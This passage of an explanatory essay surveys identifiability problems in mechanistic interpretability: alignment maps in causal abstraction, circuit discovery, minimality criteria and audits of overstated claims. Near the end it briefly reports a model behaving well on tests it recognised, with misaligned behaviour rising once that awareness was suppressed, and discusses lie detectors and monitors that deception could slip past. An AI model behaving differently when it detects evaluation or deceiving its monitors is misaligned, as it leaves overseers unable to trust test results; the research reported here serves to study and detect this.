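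Patching the first coordinate from input 42 into the run on input 17 gives (42, 17). No input produces this point, so φ⁻¹ can still send it anywhere. The two coordinates identify the source and the base, which together determine the algorithm's answer. In the proof, φ⁻¹ therefore sends (42, 17) to an unused activation vector from which the remaining layers produce that answer. Such a vector is always available because a network's output changes continuously with its activations. If a vector produces an answer by a clear margin, so do uncountably many vectors near it, while mixed points like (42, 17) are only countable.

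If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction in each layer. The table that defines φ⁻¹ contains the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to convert suitable activations into answers.

### Do real models meet the five assumptions?

The first assumption is that the inputs can be listed. This holds for text and digital images, but not for inputs that can be any real number.

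The second is that no layer gives two different inputs the same activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that violates this. Its first layer has a unit for max(0, x₁ − x₂), another for max(0, x₂ − x₁), and two similar units for x₃ and x₄. Whenever both pairs match, all four units are zero, so the layer no longer carries information about which objects were in the input. If an algorithm stores x₁ and makes its comparisons later, changing the stored value to 1 should give "no" for the input (0, 0, 1, 1) and "yes" for (1, 1, 0, 0). Both inputs have the same activations in this layer, so no alignment map there could produce both answers.

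Transformers are less likely to lose information in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights gives different inputs different activations with probability one. The proof applies to networks before training and assumes no rounding. In a small trained network, they checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations.

The third assumption is that, at every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it. Language models can violate this, because their last layer may have too few dimensions to make every token the top prediction. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

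The fourth assumption is that the network is large enough. Each of the algorithm's variables needs its own coordinate, with causes placed before their effects, and each layer needs at least one spare coordinate. Language models are usually wide enough, but they may not be deep enough. The Othello network, for example, had too few layers to update the board one move at a time.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the network solves the task on every input. Real models make mistakes, but a researcher can limit the analysis to inputs that the model gets right. For a large language model and a short algorithm, the assumptions are close enough to the truth that the theorem is a serious objection. Computers store activations with finite precision, so the supply of unused vectors is finite, but a layer of 768 sixteen-bit numbers has up to 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible states, far more than any experiment could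 use up.

### Can researchers find these alignments?

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such alignments, starting with the task of comparing pairs. Each object was a list of four numbers, and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units solved the task with over 99% accuracy. They compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map uses individual neurons, the linear map is a rotation or reflection, and the nonlinear map is an invertible neural network.

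The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the accuracy for l and r was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, as in the 2023 experiments that introduced distributed alignment search. With nonlinear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers depended on the choice of map. A researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate by the third layer.

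An algorithm that first copies x₁ scored about 50% with all three kinds of map, no better than guessing. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map exists, but training didn't find one. The nonlinear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but never exceeded 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that it probably lacked the capacity to represent such a complicated function.

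They also aligned the algorithm that computes l and r with untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

The language model experiments used indirect object identification, the same name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used with GPT-2. The proposed algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task even when fully trained, but the maps still aligned the algorithm with them, though less accurately than before training.

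The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer alignment map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy without any patch, sometimes exceeding it, and approached 100% only at the end.

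The algorithm can't strictly abstract a model that fails the task, because when the base and source are the same input, the patch changes nothing and the model gives its usual wrong answer. The high scores come from patches between different inputs, where a flexible φ⁻¹ can supply the missing computation. A researcher should also report the model's accuracy without patches and repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the method finds the algorithm there too, it is not detecting something the network learned.

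### The parallel with nonlinear ICA

In nonlinear ICA, an analyst can scramble the sources with a radius-dependent rotation and let the mixing function undo it. Here, a researcher can propose almost any variable and let φ⁻¹ produce the required outputs. In both cases, an unrestricted invertible map compensates for the differences between rival explanations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that invertible translations can carry an abstraction over to a rewritten version of the same network. Even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

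The parallel is inexact. A mixing function is an unknown part of the world, such as the acoustics of a room. The researcher adds an alignment map to a network whose functions are all known, so there may be no true φ to discover. The ambiguity also differs, because nonlinear ICA leaves the values of the hidden variables undetermined, while Sutter and colleagues' theorem leaves open which variables there are and how they interact.

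The biggest difference from causal representation learning is the role of interventions. When an engineer cuts the presenter's microphone, the recording doesn't depend on which unmixing function the analyst later considers. In an interchange intervention, the map φ determines which activations the network receives, so changing φ changes the experiment as well as its interpretation. This is why interventions that would identify variables in causal representation learning do so little to identify a network's algorithm.

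Requiring smooth functions doesn't restore uniqueness in nonlinear ICA, but it could exclude the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which may jump between neighbouring points. But in their experiments, they used neural networks, which are continuous, as alignment maps and still found alignments with untrained models.

### Does the alignment work on new inputs?

One reply is that the theorem proves only that an alignment exists. The map in the proof uses complete knowledge of every input, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. However, the high scores in their experiments were on inputs held out from training, so the maps had not simply memorised examples. The learned map failed a harder test that used different sets of names for training and testing.

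Geiger and colleagues develop this reply by comparing the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. They accept the conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, because a researcher can use even a strange alignment map to work out how to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they hold that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new situations. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the child should also solve it with arrows once they can tell up from down, but we could not predict this from a table of patches for shapes and faces.

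They also point out that Sutter and colleagues' invertible networks could not learn the trivial alignments. This held only for the algorithm that copies x₁. The same kind of map aligned the other algorithms even with random networks, so the difficulty of finding a map is weak protection against trivial alignments.

Generalisation is a better test, but it can't show on its own that a network runs one particular algorithm. A comment in the forum discussion *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* notes that if an algorithm abstracts a model on inputs 1 to n, another model can behave identically on those inputs but break the abstraction on input n + 1. Extending a result to untested inputs therefore requires an assumption about how the network processes them.

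### What linear maps rule out

Restricting φ to linear maps blocks many trivial alignments. In the two-unit network, when the base activations are (1, 1) and the source activations are (−1, 1), the output unit u₂ must fall from 1 to −1. When the base is (1, −1) and the source is (−1, −1), u₂ must rise from −1 to 1. The difference between source and base is (−2, 0) in both cases, so a linear patch adds the same vector to both bases and can't lower u₂ in one case while raising it in the other.

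This restriction needs its own justification, usually the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Geiger and colleagues offer partial support for it, noting that later layers can easily use information available through a linear map, and that variables found this way have helped to predict how models handle new versions of a task. They also knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in a nonlinear form. But small recurrent networks have learned to store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude, and no linear map would separate the two.

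Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network uses, while a flexible one may find variables that it doesn't. They were inclined to favour linear maps because linear alignment agreed with Pythia's performance during training, but they say they could not formalise this intuition.

### What linear maps leave open

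Even a linear map can create a variable that the network itself does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider two directions in a layer. Activations along the first separate inputs into two groups by some property, and moving along the second changes the output predictably. They prove that an invertible linear map can connect the two directions even if the network never does, provided that the two groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group.

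A linear alignment map can make an activation the model never uses look like its carry variable. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers, and an activation c is +1 when the ones digits produce a carry and −1 when they don't, but no later layer uses c. The model adds a second activation, t, to its answer. A linear map can read a variable along one direction and write it along another, so it can read c and write along (1, 5), changing t by 5 for every change of 1 in c. When the researcher patches from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, c changes by −2 and t by −10. The answer falls from 91 to 81, just as it would if the model used c to carry. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction of length one, so here it could change t by at most 1.

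Sutter and colleagues found alignments of this kind in trained models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although gender doesn't determine verb number in English. The demonstration is clear, but the model's ordinary outputs would show that this algorithm is false, since the model normally uses a singular verb after "the woman".

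Their second case is harder to dismiss because Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions, and a carry variable is a plausible part of its method. Rotations had failed to locate one, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter and colleagues tested this result by moving activations to many points in the learned plane and recording the answers. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. For the grammatical number of a subject, which the researchers considered a genuine variable, the inputs instead lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. The same carry signal could also shift Llama's answers by amounts other than ten, which we wouldn't expect from ordinary addition.

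Removing the learned plane reduced Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depended on it. Removing random planes left the accuracy at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points, so the learned plane may still play a small part. Other components may have compensated for the learned plane's removal.

Some researchers propose further restrictions. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends taking candidate variables from linguistic theory. This would exclude the rule that links gender to verb number, but a similar appeal to arithmetic would not exclude the carry, because the carry is a sensible hypothesis. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network and algorithm can be aligned in more than one way, and it uses linear maps that cannot lengthen vectors.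 The same limit on alignment maps would forbid writing along (1, 5). But rotations never lengthen vectors, and Sutter and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rotations too, under stricter conditions.

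## Can causal discovery single out a circuit?

Alignment maps are a problem because they let researchers construct new variables. Researchers have less freedom in circuit discovery, where they use the network's own components as the variables and look only for the connections between them that produce a behaviour. This resembles causal discovery, the branch of statistics for finding which observed variables influence others.

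### What observation leaves open

Suppose an analyst of the radio programme can measure the levels of speech, music and audience chatter separately, so that no variable is hidden. Three causal graphs might connect them:

- In a chain, speech → music → chatter, a device adjusts the music to the presenter and the audience reacts to the music.
- In the reversed chain, chatter → music → speech, the device responds to the audience and the presenter reacts to the music.
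- In a fork, speech ← music → chatter, the presenter and the audience both react to the music.

In all three graphs, speech and chatter are correlated overall but independent among moments with the same level of music. If the relations are linear and the variables Gaussian, correlations of −0.8 between speech and music and 0.8 between music and chatter give −0.64 between speech and chatter in all three graphs, so no amount of recording would let the analyst tell them apart. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and tests of independence can determine only the class.

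A fourth graph, speech → music ← chatter, belongs to a different class. Speech and chatter are independent overall but become dependent among moments with the same level of music, because if one of them doesn't account for that level, the other probably does. Music is a "collider" in this graph, and colliders of this kind let an analyst work out the direction of some arrows without an experiment. Three variables allow 25 possible graphs without loops, which fall into 11 equivalence classes.

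Even this requires three assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't influence, given its direct causes. Under faithfulness, the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. There must also be no hidden common causes, such as a producer who signals to both the presenter and the audience.

### Counting the experiments

Randomising the music would distinguish the first three graphs in one experiment, because only the chatter would respond in the chain, only the speech in the reversed chain, and both in the fork. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many such experiments a graph of any size requires, assuming also that the graph has no feedback loops.

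They consider variables in pairs. A directional test randomises one variable of a pair but not the other. If the second variable depends on the first whatever else the analyst holds fixed, an arrow runs from the first to the second. Otherwise, either the arrow runs the other way or there is no arrow. A passive test randomises neither variable and shows whether an arrow connects them. Randomising both gives no information about the pair. For every pair, the analyst needs either a directional test and a passive test, or one directional test each way.

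If the analyst randomises one variable at a time, n − 1 experiments are enough for n variables, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. Randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. Suppose the analyst numbers eight variables from 0 to 7 in binary and runs three experiments, one for each digit position, randomising the variables that have a 1 in that position. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair is tested in at least one direction. But variable 7, which is 111 in binary, is randomised every time, so the analyst never sees what influences it. Adding one passive observation solves this, for a total of log₂(8) + 1 = 4 experiments, compared with seven when randomising one variable at a time.

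In general, about log₂(n) + 1 experiments are enough for n variables if the analyst can randomise any number of them together. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments, compared with 999 if the analyst randomises one variable at a time. If the analyst can randomise only a few together, the number falls in between. For 64 variables with at most eight randomised at a time, the formula of Eberhardt and colleagues gives 19 experiments, compared with 7 with no limit and 63 with one variable at a time.

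### What changes inside a network

A researcher doesn't need these experiments to recover a trained network's causal graph. The architecture specifies every connection and its direction, the graph contains no hidden causes, and the researcher can set any activation to any value.

Passive observation, however, works worse in a network than in a radio studio. Suppose the input is a number x, one unit computes a = 2x, and a later unit computes b = a + 1. Among runs with the same x, neither a nor b varies, so they are independent even though an arrow connects them. The graph does not imply this independence, so faithfulness fails, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness could delete arrows that exist. Patching a with random values while holding x fixed would make both a and b vary again.

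The main difference from causal discovery is that circuit researchers ask which edges matter for a behaviour, in a graph where nearly all the edges exist. In Pythia-410M, each attention head or MLP block can read the output of every earlier one, giving about 80,600 edges. To test a candidate circuit, researchers keep its edges, replace the values on all the others (for instance, with values from a corrupted input), and check whether the output stays close to the original. A circuit that passes is called faithful, but the word has a different meaning in causal discovery.

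The simplest way to find such a circuit is to remove one edge at a time. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a "soft circuit" as the list of these separate effects. The score of edge e is the average of

L(network without e) − L(network),

where L measures performance. Once the researcher has fixed the inputs, the measure and the replacement values, every edge has exactly one score, so a soft circuit is unique by definition. But separate scores can be seriously misleading about how edges act together.

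### Redundant causes and cancelling paths

In one small network, the output is y = A OR B, and both units are on. In another, y = r + p − q, where the input is x = 1, r = x, and p = q = 3x. The table shows each network's output after the researcher sets units to zero.

| Units set to zero | y = A OR B | y = r + p − q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Only A, or only p | 1 | −2 |
| Only B, or only q | 1 | 4 |
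| Both A and B, or both p and q | 0 | 1 |

In the earlier OR network, each of the two units is sufficient for the output but not necessary, so removing one at a time suggests that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and warns that counterfactual interventions will systematically miss such causes. Removing both units together reveals their effect.

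When paths cancel, single removals mislead in the opposite way: p and q each look essential, but the network gives the right answer with both removed. Cancellation is also the classic way to violate faithfulness. If r were absent, y would be 0 for every input, and an analyst who looked only at x and y would find no relation between them despite the two paths connecting them. Setting p and q separately would reveal the paths, and setting both to zero would show that the answer does not require them.

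Many search methods try removing components one at a time and leave out each one whose removal does no harm. In the OR network, a search that tries A first will delete it and must then keep B. A search that starts with B will keep A instead. The circuits {A} and {B} are both faithful, and neither contains an unnecessary part. The search order determines which one the researcher reports.

### How minimal is minimal?

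A natural remedy is to insist on the smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this can mean several things. In their example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and six components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0.

The output combines all six with XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the output is simply x₂.

The circuit {v₁, …, v₅} is quasi-minimal because it has at least one component, such as v₁, whose removal breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because removing any one component breaks it. But v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing both leaves a working circuit. Subset-minimality rules out this circuit by requiring that removing any set of components breaks it. Five circuits meet that standard: {v₁} alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Only {v₁} is cardinally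 minimal, because no faithful circuit has fewer components.

So the strictest standard gives a unique answer in this network, but not in the OR network, where {A} and {B} are the same size. The smallest circuit is also not necessarily the one the network relies on. All six components are active in the ordinary computation, and the preference for {v₁} comes from the researcher's criterion.

Hadad and colleagues also work out which joint interventions are needed to find a smallest circuit. Their method requires monotonicity, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the whole network breaks the behaviour. Every faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set, because otherwise the removal would leave the circuit intact, and by monotonicity the remaining components would still produce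 the behaviour. A smallest set with a member from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. In the OR network, {A, B} is the only blocking set that contains no smaller one, so {A} and {B} are each a smallest faithful circuit.

Cancelling paths violate monotonicity, since {r} is faithful but {r, p} is not. Hadad and colleagues restore it with a stricter test, which requires a circuit to stay accurate across a continuous range of inputs and for every combination of values that the other components could take over a range at least as wide. Adding a component to a circuit that passes only fixes that component at its real value, which was already permitted, so the larger circuit also passes. {r} fails this test because p and q could take their values from different inputs and no longer cancel, so the circuit must include both. In the OR network with both units on, {A} and {B} each still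 pass, so monotonicity helps the search but doesn't make the answer unique.

Many circuits fail the harder test. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues compared circuits checked only on sampled inputs with circuits that a verification program had certified across a small neighbourhood of those inputs. Only about 19% of the circuits checked on samples stayed accurate throughout the neighbourhood. The certified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons compared with 12.6, and each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second.

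### Why not test every set?

Redundant units have to be tested together, whether there are two of them or five. A researcher who doesn't know which units are redundant would have to try every set. The graph of Pythia-410M has about 3.2 billion pairs of edges and 87 trillion triples, and the number of possible sets of edges has more than 24,000 digits.

A cleverer search might avoid most of these sets, but finding a circuit can still be computationally hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of layered network. One problem they considered is finding a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input. They prove that many variants of this problem are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can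 solve every case of these variants in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and many of the problems they studied are also hard to approximate.

This count is much larger than the logarithmic count of Eberhardt and colleagues because the questions differ. They ask whether an arrow exists between two variables, which doesn't depend on which other arrows the analyst cares about, so one experiment can test many pairs at once. But an edge's importance to a behaviour can depend on any combination of the other edges.

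These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also identify less ambitious problems that are tractable, including the search for a quasi-minimal circuit. The researcher lists the components in some order and tests the network with different numbers of them removed from the start of the list. With none removed the behaviour is intact, and with all removed it is gone, so at some point removing one more component must break it. Binary search finds such a point in about 17 tests for 80,600 edges. The circuit left just before that point needs the next component on the list, but it may still contain thousands of unnecessary ones.

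Another of their definitions, the necessary circuit, avoids choosing among alternatives. It consists of the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share. This set is unique, but it may be too small to explain anything, and in the OR network it is empty.

### Counting every explanation

In a small enough network, a researcher can test every possible set of connections. Méloux and colleagues did this with their 2025 XOR network, which has 18 connections (6 + 9 + 3) and therefore only 262,144 possible sets. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

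Each circuit then needed an interpretation in terms of logic gates. Activations are continuous, so the interpreter has to decide which values of each neuron count as "true". If a neuron has a different activation on each of the four inputs, the dividing line can go in three places and either side can be "true", which gives six readings of that neuron. Some combinations of readings don't make sense as a set of gates, but the perfect circuits still had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of a network with seven computing units.

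Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started from candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 alignments that were perfect and minimal, meaning they used no unnecessary neurons.

The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. Training one network on several logical functions at once tended to reduce that number, presumably because the functions had to share the same neurons, but did not generally reduce it to one.

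It is hard to say what these counts imply for a language model. XOR has only four inputs, and each additional input could rule out wrong explanations. But a larger network has far more candidate circuits, and the toy experiments can't show which effect is stronger. The counts may also exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits can differ by only one harmless connection, and two interpretations can differ only in the position of one dividing line.

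### Many edge lists in language models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated how much circuits vary in real language models and whether that variation is meaningful. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, in that order, and the model had to repeat the target.

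They drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a control mixture of all four. For each model and condition, they drew three separate sets of prompts and ran a standard search on each, which gave 75 circuits in total. The search deletes an edge if replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined edges, while two from the same band shared 38.5%. Across the five models, the two averages never differed by more than about three percentage points. Word frequency therefore had a real but small influence on which edges the search selected. Most of the variation that made the circuits look specialised was also present within a single band.

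To test whether the differences had a function, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges selected in all five conditions and added the edges unique to one band. Specialised edges should help mainly on their own band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. In the smallest model, the gain on the other bands was 81% of the gain on their own. About nine in ten of these band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three searches on their band.

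Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions were almost sufficient by themselves. In every model above 70 million parameters, they closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and a full circuit. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found circuits that had different edges but transferred broadly.

These results might have arisen only because the tests couldn't detect specialisation. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, each signalled by a cue. Under the first rule, the model had to copy from the prompt. Under the second, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, removing attention heads damaged performance on the first rule and removing MLP layers damaged performance on the second, so the two rules relied on different parts. The circuits for the two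 rules shared only 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

The way researchers evaluate a circuit also affects how many circuits seem valid. A strict evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. A common, looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. In the largest model, the edges common to all conditions had an accuracy of about 0.12 under the strict evaluation and about 0.97 under the looser one. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect because the looser evaluation also keeps connections outside the circuit.

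### One mechanism or several?

Transfer between bands isn't enough to show that the circuits share one mechanism. In the OR network, {A} and {B} would both work on every input that turns both units on, but they would still be separate routes to the answer. The two-rule task doesn't test for this possibility, because its routes produce different answers and so can't substitute for each other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the models with each circuit's edges removed and all the others kept. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. In the OR network, by contrast, B could still produce the answer after {A} was removed. The copying models apparently had no complete second route outside any of these circuits, although the corrupted values could have disrupted a backup that would otherwise have worked. Together with the success of the widely shared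 edges, this result suggests that the circuits share a core with many interchangeable additions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues are cautious about the cause. They distinguish three possibilities, which are an unstable search, a task with several equally good minimal circuits, and a model with several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two. They note that testing the third would require the targeted removal of several circuits, a kind of joint intervention that exposes an OR. The study also doesn't cover some possible forms of specialisation, because its search keeps or removes each edge at all text positions together and doesn't separate the features inside a component.

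Their explanation doesn't obviously extend to the two GPT-2 circuits of Chen and colleagues, which each passed a strict evaluation but shared only 4.1% of their edges. Ordinary repeated searches lack the penalty that reduced the overlap between those two circuits, so they may keep finding a common core even where a very different circuit would also work. If the model could still do the task with either GPT-2 circuit removed, but not with both removed, that would be good evidence that it has two separate routes for doing the task.

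Some differences between the circuits for different inputs may be more than noise. Sun computed soft circuits for Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. Grouping problems whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Gemma was also more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. This match between the families and Gemma's accuracy is a reason to take the differences seriously. But the rankings come from removing single edges, which can miss redundant ones, and Sun didn't run the kind of transfer test that showed the frequency bands were interchangeable.

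## Do interpretability claims need identifiability?

Researchers often get useful results from probes, steering vectors and circuits without proving that any of them is unique. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless argue in their position paper that an interpretability claim should specify the estimand (the exact quantity the researcher wants to know), which interventions are allowed, and which answers fit the evidence equally well.

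Suppose patching 12 neurons makes a model refuse more requests. The experiment directly measures the average change in refusals on the tested prompts, so if that is the estimand, it doesn't matter whether patching 12 other neurons would have had the same effect. But if the estimand is *the* set of neurons that produces refusals, these 12 are only one possible answer, because any other set that passes the same test could also be the answer.

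A researcher may therefore know a quantity exactly without having a unique explanation, just as the total volume of speech and music was known even though the rotation was unknown.

How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a two-way classifier needs only an affine guarantee, because an invertible linear map preserves a linear boundary. Editing a single fact would require separate variables. For steering, they think it may be enough to recover blocks of related concepts, though no one could steer gender alone if its block also contained occupation. They leave the weakest guarantee that works for each task to be found by experiment.

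### How often the wording outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. They placed each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). For example, training a probe is on the first level, and the phrase "the circuit" is on the third. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher level than its method.

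Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 63%. The gap was one level in 76 claims, typically because a paper described a patching result as a complete mechanism. It was two levels in the other 23, as when a paper used a probe to conclude that a model "encodes" something. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain them.

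The coding was only moderately reliable. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did most of it under human oversight. It and six other models then coded the same claims from fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance that a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6 would count as substantial agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models reached 0.66 for the methods but only 0.56 for the wording, and all seven gave the wording the same code for just 34% of the claims. The share of claims coded as having a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Even agreement would be limited evidence of accuracy, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

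The result also depends on the coding rules. A hedge such as "may encode" didn't lower a claim's level. If phrases like "the circuit" are just conventional names, the share with a gap falls to 47.0%. The rules also conflict with the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers, which puts "X encodes Y" on the first level instead of the third. A researcher who used a probe and wrote "encodes" would pass the checklist but have a two-level gap in the study.

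Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures how readers could misinterpret the wording and isn't evidence against the findings themselves. It also doesn't show how many of the findings have equally good alternatives. Finding that out would take new experiments.

### Two iron filings

Joshi and colleagues argue that what a researcher can identify depends on the interactions available. They compare a magnetised iron filing with an ordinary one. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

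Similarly, unit A in the earlier OR network looks like a disconnected unit until the researcher removes unit B as well.

On this view, a researcher needn't assume that the activations contain a list of true concepts. If two descriptions agree under every available interaction, the researcher can treat them as equivalent, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same point. A claim of uniqueness is then relative to the tests available, and a new kind of test could overturn it.

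The magnet comparison fits interchange interventions less well, because a flexible alignment map can create the difference that the researcher thinks it detected.

### Explanations that survive a change of description

Joshi and colleagues report that Barbiero and colleagues (2026) define interpretability by symmetries, meaning transformations that should leave the meaning of an explanation unchanged. If two internal descriptions of a model produce the same behaviour and a transformation connects them, any difference between the resulting explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of description.

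Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. The swap may make the claim "neuron 5 detects questions" false, but it will still be true that one neuron in the layer detects questions.

Joshi and colleagues see this account as complementary to identifiability, but they object that it doesn't explain how violating a symmetry would make a particular method fail. They also object that preferring symmetries that people find interpretable could hide structure that affects the model's behaviour.

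The first objection has an answer in some cases. If the evidence determines a plane of features but not the axes within it, the axes can point in different directions in two training runs. A researcher who labels one axis and steers along it may get different side effects after retraining. The second objection is harder to answer, because we can't tell from the symmetries whether the structure they leave out is important.

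### Judging methods by their results

Some interpretability teams now put less emphasis on complete explanations. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explain why their team no longer aims mainly to reverse-engineer whole networks. They start from a practical goal and measure progress with a proxy task, an objective test on current models. For instance, if the goal is to discover hidden aims in future systems, researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and ask colleagues who don't know what the aim is to find it.

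The team's work on SAEs was one reason for the change. For much of 2024 the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, which revealed little about what SAEs were good for. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had expected probes based on a few SAE features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but mostly they didn't. SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a representation of whether the model knows facts about a named person or thing.

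Google DeepMind would judge ambitious reverse-engineering by the same standard. Identifiability has had mixed results so far. The sparse shift autoencoder has an identifiability guarantee designed for steering, but in tests by Mueller and colleagues it was less selective than an ordinary TopK SAE.

A steering vector can also be useful when researchers understand little about how it works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

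*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components and explaining how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so the team expects that reading a model's text may catch fewer problems. The team also investigates incidents where models behaved badly.

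These tasks require different kinds of evidence. A monitor that warns of bad behaviour can be useful if its warnings are accurate, even if nobody knows why they are. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of the situation drove its decision. If two such explanations fit the record equally well but would require different repairs, the investigators need evidence that distinguishes them. A team that gives up on explaining the whole network may therefore still need identifiability for a narrower question.

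### When success on a proxy transfers

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now".

Suppose a test contains 100 honest answers and 100 lies, and the model writes an admission before every lie. A detector of admissions and a detector of deception would both score 100%, so a researcher couldn't tell from this test which one they have. Adding lies without admissions would distinguish them, because the admission detector would miss all of those lies.

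This requirement is weaker than uniqueness, because a researcher doesn't have to choose between two detectors that both work everywhere people will use them.

Google DeepMind also warns that a method can overfit to its proxy, and recommends testing it on different data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the fidelity of proxies as an open problem in the field. The two sides therefore agree on many of the experiments, but Joshi and colleagues think researchers can use identifiability theory to work out which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is false.

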